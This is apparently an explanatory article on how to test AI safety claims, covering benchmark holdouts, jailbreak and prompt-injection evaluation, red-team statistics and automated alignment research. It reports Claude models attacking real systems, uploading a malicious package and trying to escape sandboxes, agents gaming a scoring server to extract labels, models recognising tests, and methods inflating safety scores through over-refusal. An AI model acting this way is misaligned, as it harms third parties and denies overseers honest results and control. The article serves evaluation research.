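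In six cases the larger model came from the same family as the target, so only size changed deliberately. In the other four (jailbreaks, power seeking, social bias and concealing uncertainty), both size and family changed. The study tested each method on only one larger model. It therefore supports the claim that these methods often still work after a moderate increase in size. The four results that also involve a change of family are encouraging, but each is a single case.

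Petri's tier depended on the experiment. Chen and colleagues also had agents treat ten safety problems at once in two much larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and had a weaker Claude model treat an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In both cases they used Petri to score each attempt, which made it the development set, so a good Petri score in these runs is not a holdout result.

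### What happened when agents climbed one benchmark

Chen and colleagues suspected that their methods generalised because the agents had to improve their scores on several benchmarks at once. To check, they had one team work on prompt injection with a single scored benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, and then tested the team's winning method on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Role in this experiment | Headroom closed |
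|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | The only one the agents climbed | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | Unseen | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | Unseen | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | Unseen, agentic format | 69.4% |

Chen and colleagues write that the method was specific to one benchmark's surface. In the text they mention only the two Tensor Trust results, and the 69.4% on InjecAgent appears only in a chart. They classify InjecAgent as the distant holdout in this suite, and the method did almost as well on it as on the benchmark the agents had optimized against. It failed on the two Tensor Trust benchmarks, which were close enough to serve as development material in the main experiment.

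A method can therefore fail a near tier and still pass a more distant one. A team that tested the tiers in order and stopped at the first failure would never have discovered that the method worked for an agent with tools, while a team that tested only on InjecAgent would have announced that the method stops prompt injection in general. Passing a distant tier usually supports claims about nearer cases, but here it did not. It is safer to run every tier, whatever the results on the others.

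One possible explanation is that the declared axes missed the relevant similarity, which is where the attack appears. In both Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent, a hostile instruction is hidden in data the model is processing for someone else. In Tensor Trust, an online game, players attack the model through the messages they send it. The method may have taught the model to ignore hostile instructions in data but nothing about attacks in the user's message. This is a guess about a single run, but the team could test it by moving the same attack from the data into the user's message.

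A larger experiment on jailbreaks was less encouraging. Three teams of eight agents each optimized for a different benchmark: HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. They proposed 1,188 methods and scored 453. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the headroom on the respective benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning method on three scores the team hadn't optimized for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team.

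One of the three unseen scores in that average is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers, according to the caption in the web version by Chen and colleagues. A method that made the model refuse more prompts of every kind would raise the two attack scores and lower this one, so the average could stay near zero even if resistance to jailbreaks had carried over. This probably doesn't fully explain the average. In the detailed results, one score rose and two fell, so at least one attack score must have fallen.

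A method could raise its safety score by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. On HarmBench, methods that failed the study's over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the check required 58%. Each tier of a jailbreak ladder therefore needs its own harmless requests, or the highest scores will go to models that refuse nearly everything.

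Chen and colleagues reasonably recommend climbing as many benchmarks as possible, but every benchmark used for development is lost as a holdout. A team with six benchmarks might climb four, use the fifth to choose the finalist and keep the sixth sealed. Climbing all six would probably produce a better method, but the team would have no holdout left to show the improvement.

### Do near tiers predict far ones?

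If scores on near tiers reliably predicted scores on far ones, a team could skip most of the expensive far-tier tests. Chen and colleagues examined this relationship for two failures. They ranked the methods that passed the capability check, picked four from across the ranking, and ran 100 three-turn audits on each. Lower Petri scores indicate safer behavior.

| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
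|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Between the bottom and the middle of the ranking, higher development scores went with much safer behavior in the audits. Between the middle and the top, audit results improved little, and the top method did no better than the middle one on deception. A method at the bottom had a slightly positive development score, yet it made the model significantly more deceptive in the audits than no training did.

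Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the flattening. The development benchmarks may have a ceiling, so that once a method satisfies them, further gains no longer correspond to better audit results. The small target models and the 30 minutes of training may limit how safe any method can make the models. Or the returns may be steady but logarithmic, so that the curve looks flat near the top on a linear scale. They say that testing four methods on two failures isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. A team could try to distinguish them by adding benchmarks to the suite, training larger models for longer, and auditing many more methods from the upper half of the ranking.

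The audit scale may contribute, because a prompt injection score of 2.1 is close to the minimum of 1 and leaves little room for improvement. That can't explain the deception result, where scores levelled off in the middle of the scale. The winner's curse could explain some of it.

In another experiment that adds to this doubt, Chen and colleagues repeated the search for sycophancy and power seeking but allowed only methods that an AI judge considered novel. On sycophancy, the best novel method closed 34% of the headroom, compared with 23% for the ordinary search, but it did worse under Petri and was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, both searches closed 41%, but the novel method was far safer under Petri. The development score did not identify the safer method in either case.

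Image researchers once had a much more optimistic answer. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models on test images from the same source as their training data and on images from elsewhere. Within each pair of test sets, the two accuracies usually lay almost exactly on a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(far accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(near accuracy) + b.

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The values of a and b depend on the pair of test sets. In a hypothetical case where a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy on the near set would have 78% on the far set, and a model with 95% would have 87%.

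For models trained on the image collection CIFAR-10 and tested on a reconstruction of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. For satellite photographs from later years, it explained 98.4%. Simple older methods lay on the same line as large neural networks, and changing a model's settings or training time mostly moved it along the line. Where such a line holds, a team can choose between models using the near tier alone. It still needs the far tier to find out how well a model performs there, because the line's parameters, a and b, have to be measured.

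Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions to this linear trend. When the task was finding tumours in tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The trend also did not hold for some artificial distortions, such as certain kinds of random noise.

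Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) later found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can also be enough to break the correlation between near and far accuracy. The workshop version adds that the correlation can then become negative, so that models that do better on the near set tend to do worse on the far set. According to *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), models with similar near accuracy can perform drastically differently when the categories in the images change. For corrupted versions of the original images, near accuracy was the best predictor available, though not a dependable one. A near tier may therefore predict performance under one kind of shift but not another.

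A strong correlation can also come from the choice of far test. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes many of these correlations to test sets that don't change the misleading cues a model might rely on. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates such a cue with cows on grass and camels on sand. A model that identifies cows by the grass will do well on new photographs of cows on grass, and its errors will appear only when the backgrounds change. In the jailbreak example, role-play is a misleading cue if every role-play prompt contains a harmful request.

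Averages can hide the same problem inside a single test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard far test sets and found groups of related examples, sometimes more than half of the set, on which models with higher near accuracy did worse. Their method looks for such groups deliberately, so it shows that they exist but not how often a team would meet them in use. The result is still a good reason to report each tier by topic and kind of attack as well as in total.

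In *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), the distance of the test predicted the result better than the score on familiar data did. The paper studies data from several sources that differ in how common each label is, so a model can use the source as a shortcut to the answer. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy on familiar data did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy after a shift. The size of the shift was a strong predictor, and models generally did better when the test data was closer to the training data. Five runs are few, but a team would hope to see this pattern if its declared axis is the one that matters.

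The image studies also differ from a safety ladder in how the models were chosen. Miller and colleagues compared models that had not been tuned against the far test or picked from hundreds for the highest near score. An automated researcher does search through hundreds of candidates for the highest near score, and the single-benchmark experiments show how easily it finds methods that raise one score and little else. The linear relationship between near and far scores may hold for ordinary models but fail for the few that such a search selects.

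A jailbreak team can check whether tier 1 rankings hold on tier 3 with modest extra work. It tests its best recipe, a mediocre one and a poor one on tier 3 and compares their order with the order on tier 1. If the order is the same, the team can use tier 1 to discard weak ideas early with some confidence. If the order changes, the team should take more candidates through to tier 3 and choose among them there. In both cases, it does not use the seven sealed models until it has frozen a single recipe.

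## Testing the claim that one model is safe

A team that claims only that its homework helper is safe can run every test on the product itself. It has to vary the users, their wording, the attacks, the conversation length and the material that the model's tools bring in, each across the full range that the claim covers.

### Setting each range from the stated use

The invented helper works in English and allows conversations of up to 20 messages. Its safety claim covers the kinds of jailbreak that were public at release. Suppose the helper can also open web pages that students link to. The team can take most of its ranges from the product's limits.

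| What varies | Where the range comes from | What the holdout needs |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Who can open an account | Requests from students in a trial and from outside writers who had no part in development |
| Attacks | Kinds of jailbreak public at release | Several kinds that the team never trained or tuned on |
| Conversation length | The limit of 20 messages | Conversations of 1, 5, 10 and 20 messages, with a failure rate for each length |
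| Tools | The page reader | Ordinary web pages, and pages containing hostile instructions |

If students in the trial typically send four messages, a random sample of 500 conversations may include only a few with 20. The team should add more long conversations to the test, then weight the results for each length by its share of real use when calculating an overall rate. It should also combine the axes in some tests, for example by putting a hostile web page late in a long conversation.

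The length of a test matters partly because a model can become less likely to follow an instruction as a run continues. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during hacking exercises. The researchers replayed parts of a run by one model, Claude Mythos 5, and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but it stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A test that always put the reminder last would not have shown this drop.

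### Changes that end the claim

A claim that one model is safe covers one configuration of weights, system prompt, tools and any filters around the model. Anthropic's experiments show how much changing one of these can matter.

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the exercise's fictional target. In replays, it kept accessing the company's site about 69% of the time. A banner on the site forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and a firmer note in the user's turn cut it to zero. An unreleased Anthropic model searched for other systems after its assigned target shut down. When the researchers gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding the target gone.

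Fine-tuning had a large effect in the other direction. In a simplified simulation of an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, Claude Opus 4.8 never carried out the attack, but a version that Anthropic had trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. That training was meant to produce a badly behaved model, so tuning the homework helper on algebra lessons would probably change its behavior much less, though the team can't know how much less without testing.

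The safety claim therefore no longer covers the helper once the team fine-tunes it again, gives it a new tool or rewrites its system prompt. The helper may still be safe, but the old result came from testing an earlier version. The team can rerun the same holdout on the new version, unless it made the change to fix failures that the holdout exposed. A team that expects to edit the prompt every week could instead claim that the helper is safe across system prompts, and test it with several prompts it didn't use in development.

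The claim should also state whether filters are running. Anthropic ran its hacking exercises without the filters that ship with its released models, and later found that those filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The incidents are therefore much stronger evidence against a claim about the models alone than against a claim about a product with the filters on.

### Holding out whole sources

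Filters need testing too, and tests of them show what can go wrong when a holdout covers the right kinds of input but takes them from familiar sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts were plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, or text with instructions planted in emails or tool output. The harmless ones included office emails and general questions. Each classifier scored a prompt by taking a weighted sum of a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt.

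Fomin tested these classifiers in three ways. Cross-validation pooled all the datasets and withheld a different fifth of the prompts each time. A second test used the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. The third, leave-one-dataset-out, trained a classifier on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The table gives results for classifiers that used the model Llama-3.1-8B. The area under the curve (AUC) is another name for the c-statistic, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

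| Test | What the classifier saw in training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | Other prompts from every dataset | 0.996 |
| Official test sets | Other prompts from the same datasets | 0.997 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | Nothing from the dataset under test | 0.912 |

At an AUC of 0.997, the classifier scores the harmless prompt higher in about 3 of every 1,000 pairs of a malicious and a harmless prompt. At 0.912, it does so in about 88. The drop from cross-validation ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models, and it also varied by dataset. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% on the official test set to 69.1% with the whole dataset held out, while on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

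The likely reason is that a prompt's source can reveal its label. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. The office emails, for example, were all harmless, so a classifier could learn that anything laid out like an email is safe. That rule works on withheld emails from the same dataset but fails on an attack that arrives by email. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

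This doesn't prove that such shortcuts cause the gap, and Fomin makes no causal claim. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts moved the AUC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. The gap still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, where the source alone doesn't determine the label. Seven standard remedies also didn't close the gap. Some of the lost accuracy may come from using a fixed cut-off score, since the best cut-off varied widely between datasets. But users of a real filter must also choose a cut-off before applying it to new traffic, so they would see that loss too.

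Leave-one-dataset-out trains a new classifier for each round, so it estimates how well the training procedure works on a new source. A team with one finished model can't retrain it this way. It has to find prompts from sources that weren't used in development. Each source should supply both harmful and harmless prompts, and the team should report its results separately. In Fomin's tests, a classifier using Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in one dataset, and a classifier using a small Qwen model caught none of them.

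### Three conditions for a red-team result

In red teaming, people or programs try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from such a test. Statistical sufficiency requires enough trials to detect the difference that matters. Distributional validity requires test inputs that represent the inputs in use. Structural generalisation requires the model's robustness to extend beyond the prompts in the test. Fomin's official test sets held almost 49,000 prompts, which was plenty for the first condition, but they still gave a misleading picture of results on new sources.

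Kaur checked the second condition for two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, by comparing their prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and about 0.06 to the real queries. The benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could settle this.

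The third condition fails if a model has learned to refuse certain phrasings. It might refuse to explain how to make a poison but explain how people used to make it. The homework team can put each harmful request into several forms, such as the past tense, a code or a role-play, and count the requests that the helper refuses in every form. Kaur also recommends reporting the difference between the success rates of known and new families of attack.

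### Zero failures in n tests

Suppose the homework team runs 548 conversations and finds no failures. If the helper fails in a share p of such conversations, and the results are independent, the chance of a clean run of n conversations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 548 conversations, the limit is about 0.55%, or 1 in 183. The true failure rate may be zero, but a run with no failures doesn't rule out a rate near that limit.

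That is more than enough to support a claim that at most 5% of jailbreaks succeed, but far too little for a claim that the helper gives usable weapon instructions at most once in 100,000 attempts, which would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure. Kaur calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass a 520-prompt benchmark without failing once.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean run on 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to bring that chance down to about 5% |
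|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

Kaur uses these figures to argue against dismissing benchmarks altogether, because a clean run is strong evidence that a model has no common failures. For failures so rare that no affordable test is large enough to rule them out, Kaur recommends that laboratories admit this and name the other evidence they rely on.

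The formula also assumes that results are independent, but test conversations often come from a few templates. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. If the team wrote about 22 templates with 25 variations each, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 548 conversations then count as about 161 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 1.9%. Kaur calls this a rough adjustment and recommends modeling the dependence for a formal report.

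The team also has to state what it is counting. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. The card doesn't give the number of bad responses, so readers can't work out how likely a user was to receive one.

The 0.55% limit applies only to conversations like those in the sample. If 2% of real conversations include a linked web page and none of the 548 sampled conversations did, the helper could fail in all of that 2%. The overall failure rate could be as high as 0.98 × 0.55% + 2%, or about 2.5%. Testing more conversations without web pages would barely lower this upper limit.

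### People who search for failures

Unlike a student, who may give up after a refusal, an attacker rewrites the request and uses each refusal to guide the next attempt. The attacker will look for attacks beyond those the team holds out, so no fixed holdout can represent this person. Fomin makes no claim about such attackers and cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences.

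The team can hire people to attack the helper, but it has to count their work correctly. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial by Kaur's reckoning. An independent second trial needs another operator, or a fresh start that uses nothing from the first. If five campaigns all fail, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45% for the success rate of similar campaigns. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small number.)

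Five campaigns can nevertheless be strong evidence if the attackers are good at telling weak models from strong ones. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. Each failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign breaks an unsafe model with probability q₁ = 0.9 and a safe one with probability q₀ = 0.1, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. It takes about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. If q₀ is 0.85, a failed campaign reduces the odds by only a third, because the attackers break nearly every model, safe or not, and their failure may just be bad luck.

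To estimate q₁, the homework team can have the same kind of attackers try to break a model with a known weakness, such as the helper before its jailbreak training. Kaur calls this a positive control and finds that laboratories often build one but almost never report how often the attack succeeded on it. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe.

The team should then state its claim in terms of effort, for example that none of five experienced attackers got usable instructions from the helper in 40 hours each, without access to its weights. The claim needs a date, because someone may publish a better technique the following week. A fixed set of attacks is still worth running because it takes little work and lets the team compare two versions of the helper on the same material.

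### Models that recognise tests

Everything above assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and then a larger sample doesn't help. If the helper took all 548 clean conversations to be tests, they show only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Positive controls may also mislead, because a red team may easily elicit bad behaviour from a control model that doesn't notice the test and then fail with a target model that does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

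Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In the simulated hacking exercises that Anthropic built after the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 caused severe harm only in runs where it wrote, correctly, that the environment or the people in it were fake. During the real incident, it wrote much the same about the real internet. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the evidence from that run one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. How often a model mentions a test is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it could tell the test from a real situation.

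Developers can make tests harder to recognise. When Anthropic revised audit scenarios for Petri, it added specific and varied names and places, cut language that suggested a lack of oversight, and moved the opportunity to misbehave later in the conversation. Anthropic has also studied a "realism win rate", which measures how easy it is to tell an audit transcript from real use, much as a membership model measures distance. The homework team can make its tests realistic more easily than most, because it can run them inside the ordinary product, with the usual system prompt, and base them on conversations from the trial.

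### What Anthropic's audits had missed

The September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which four Claude models attacked real systems over seven runs. A contractor had built the exercises. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python users install code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

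Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no intended solution within its scope. The incident runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run, whereas the Petri audits that Chen and colleagues ran had at most five turns. Anthropic's internal audit tool is more elaborate than the first public version of Petri, but the company is now extending its audits to runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and settings with several agents.

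It has also made three new scenarios a standard part of pre-release testing. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 are newer models.

| Scenario and what counts as a failure | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise whose only solution is out of scope: at least one severely harmful act | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Coding tasks that are impossible inside the sandbox: an attempt to get out | 59% | 15% | 0% |
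| Simplified attack on Hugging Face: carrying out the attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are poor estimates of failure in real use, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often users create such conditions. The comparison between models is more informative, although Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact order. The zeros in the last row are meaningful because the model trained to reward hack, which served as a positive control, scored 38% there. Its score shows that the scenario can detect a model disposed to attack.

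Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. A safety claim about a homework helper could still hold despite these incidents, but one about coding agents is harder to defend, because Mythos 5 tried to get out of the sandbox in most runs even though the tasks came from general software work.

The assessment also describes a choice that the earlier tests were too weak to guide. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early training environments designed to teach appropriate limits and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now considers omitting those environments a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

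The new scenarios will become development material if Anthropic uses them to choose between training changes. The company also expects that other gaps remain. Outsiders could help by writing further scenarios and keeping them from the people who train the models.

A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how narrow a finding about one fixed model can be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, this time with internet access that AISI had deliberately enabled. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes one run in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI found that the model carried on even after it repeatedly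 received information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. Yet in the September replays, one unambiguous line stating that a system was on the public internet had always stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route. Anyone who had concluded in September that the model stops when it learns a target is real would have had to withdraw the claim in October, although the weights were the same.

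## Testing the claim that a method works on current open models

The jailbreak team claims that its recipe at least halves jailbreak success on current open chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The team did not use most of those models to develop the recipe. Each model the team tests provides only one observation of whether the recipe works on such models, no matter how many prompts the team runs on it.

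### Why more prompts don't help

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tests a defence that paraphrases each prompt. The defence cut jailbreak success from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Mistral-7B success rose from 50% to 60%. Each figure comes from only 20 prompts, so the rise on Mistral amounts to two prompts and may be chance. With the defence in place, the gap between 5% on Llama and 60% on Mistral is too large to be chance, and nobody could have predicted the Mistral result from a test on Llama alone.

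Testing more prompts on one model narrows the interval for that model but doesn't show whether the effect holds on others. *SameFact* (2026) measures how strongly the same safety facts affect a model's first action, and how this sensitivity changes with the available choices. One change to the choices raised sensitivity by 13.1 points in a Qwen model (95% interval 10.8 to 15.4) but lowered it by 4.3 points in a Mistral model and 6.3 points in a Gemma model, and neither of the latter two intervals included zero.

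The arithmetic is simple. Let τ be the standard deviation of a recipe's true results across models, and σ the standard deviation of the result on a single prompt. If a team tests m randomly chosen models with n prompts each, the standard error of the average result is

√(τ²/m + σ²/(mn)).

Suppose that refusal rates after treatment vary between models with a standard deviation of 15 points. A model either refuses a prompt or doesn't, so the standard deviation for a single prompt is at most 50 points. At that maximum, 1,000 prompts on one model give an estimate of the average refusal rate across models with a standard error of about 15.1 points, and a million prompts would only reduce it to 15.0. With 100 prompts on each of ten models, also 1,000 in total, the standard error is 5 points.

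### Choosing the models to test

To sample from "current open chat models", the jailbreak team first needs a list of them. It could include every chat model of the right size whose developer released the weights in the 12 months before a stated date. It would group models that share a pretrained ancestor into one family, so fifty hobbyists' versions of one Llama model would count as one family. Suppose this leaves 40 models from 12 families.

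The team should also check that each model has the problem the recipe is meant to fix. If jailbreaks succeed 2% of the time on an untreated model, 150 prompts will produce about three successes, too few to tell whether the recipe halved that rate. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which tests a defence against people who strip safety training from open models, used a preregistered screen that required every model to produce harmful content under attack before its defence training began. A team that uses such a screen must write it into the claim, for example as "models on which at least 10% of jailbreaks succeed before treatment".

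Testing several sizes of model from one family isn't enough, as the technique DoLa illustrates. DoLa is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the model's word probabilities at its last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability rose in between. The original paper reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) retested DoLa on ten models from seven families. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%. Of the other nine models, only Pythia improved, from 23% to 26%. Five stayed the same and three got worse, with the largest drop, from 44% to 39%, on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

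Llama 2 and Llama 3 were among the models that didn't improve, so a shared brand name doesn't guarantee that a technique will carry over. A family should be defined by how its models were made, so a new generation trained from scratch may belong in a separate family.

*Fool's Gold* studies model size and model family separately, as tiers 2 and 3 of the jailbreak ladder do. It uses Qwen3.5 at 9, 27 and 122 billion parameters to study size, and models from the Qwen3, gpt-oss, Gemma and GLM lines to study family.

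Even a good spread of model families is a sample, often one chosen for convenience. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) reports statistical tests covering five families and states that they "are not tests over a population of model families".

### Freezing the recipe

Before opening the holdout, the team freezes the recipe, meaning the steps, the training data, the code and the rule for choosing settings. Some things must still change on a new model. For example, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, needs new weights because another model's activations have a different length and meaning. Training those weights by the written procedure does not alter the recipe.

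| What the team does on a new model | Is it still the same method? |
|---|---|
| Runs a fixed calculation, such as refitting a probe or generating refusals with the new model | Yes |
| Picks settings from a written list, using separate tuning prompts and a fixed budget | Yes, if the claim includes this search |
| Fixes a crash caused by the new model's file format, without looking at scores | Yes, if the team reports the fix |
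| Adds, removes or replaces a step or a set of training data | No |
| Picks settings by their score on the holdout | Yes, but the score is no longer a test result |

*Fool's Gold* rebuilds everything that depends on the model, including the attack and the decoy answers, but keeps the same prompt pool. Model-specific settings cover only technical matters, such as how the model splits text into tokens. If a frozen recipe won't run on a listed model, the team should count that model as a failure, because someone using the recipe would also consider it one.

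The result can depend heavily on how much retuning the claim allows. Da Silva and colleagues also tested function vectors, which are lists of numbers extracted from examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding the vector to a model's activations should make the model do the task without seeing any examples. They tried 11 tasks on models from 14 families and counted how often the vector recovered at least 90% of the accuracy the model reached with five examples in its prompt. With settings close to the original ones, this happened in 20% of model-task combinations. After a search over eight vector strengths and eight choices for the number of model components, it happened in 52%.

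Someone who downloads the method and runs it as published should expect something like the first percentage. The second is closer to what an expert with time to experiment could achieve, and it is probably too high even as an estimate of that, because Da Silva and colleagues took the best score over all the settings on a test set of 50 word pairs. The jailbreak team should report its recipe's results both with the original settings and after the permitted search.

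### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues published an experiment in which AI agents searched for ways to train a strong model using only a weak model's judgments. The weak teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the strong student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has 4 billion. The researchers chose this pair because the performance gap was large, the teacher still did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

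They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student trained by the teacher − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, and a student trained by the teacher is right 75% of the time, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

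The researchers used three tasks, each a choice between two labels. For each task, they built one test set from the same source as the training data and another meant to be out of distribution.

| Task | Training and same-source test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two chat responses | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Checking answers to maths problems | DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME competition, 2024 and 2025 |
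| Checking computer code | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the chat task. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. Their best method had a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

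The score on the server included the out-of-distribution data, so the agents were optimising against it from the start. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set with an OOD split". Some agents extracted labels from the server by changing a single prediction and watching whether the PGR went up. The researchers considered limiting submissions, but found that a limit stopped such tricks only when set at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic's news post about the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), states that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task. That removes the cheating they noticed but does not correct for the winner's curse. The human figure also comes from a search on the same data, but a much smaller one, so the comparison probably favours the agents.

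The better evidence comes from applying two of the chat methods to maths and code. The researchers allowed themselves to retune settings but not add or remove components. The method with the highest chat score had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still about twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code than for maths.

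Finally, the researchers tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful chat responses. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

| Result | What changed from development | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 on chat, against 0.23 for humans | Nothing | Agents can find methods that score highly on this task with this pair of models |
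| 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code | Task | After retuning, the best method also helps on two other tasks with this pair |
| 0.75 on maths and a loss on code | Task | The other method carries over to maths but not to code |
| 0.5 points on Claude Sonnet 4 | Model, data and training system | The method tried there works on a production model, which this result doesn't support |

The Qwen results all come from one teacher and one student, so they count as only one observation for a claim about open models in general. The maths and code tests are good holdouts for a claim about tasks. To test whether the method works on current open models, the researchers would have had to freeze the best method and apply it to students from other open families, but the study reports no such test.

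### Which method went to Claude Sonnet 4?

Anthropic's two accounts of the last experiment differ on which method the researchers tried on Sonnet 4. According to the news post, it was the agents' "most effective method". The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method's effect vanished in production. But the technical post by Wen and colleagues identifies it as EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat. The best method scored 0.97, and another method in the same post scored 0.93.

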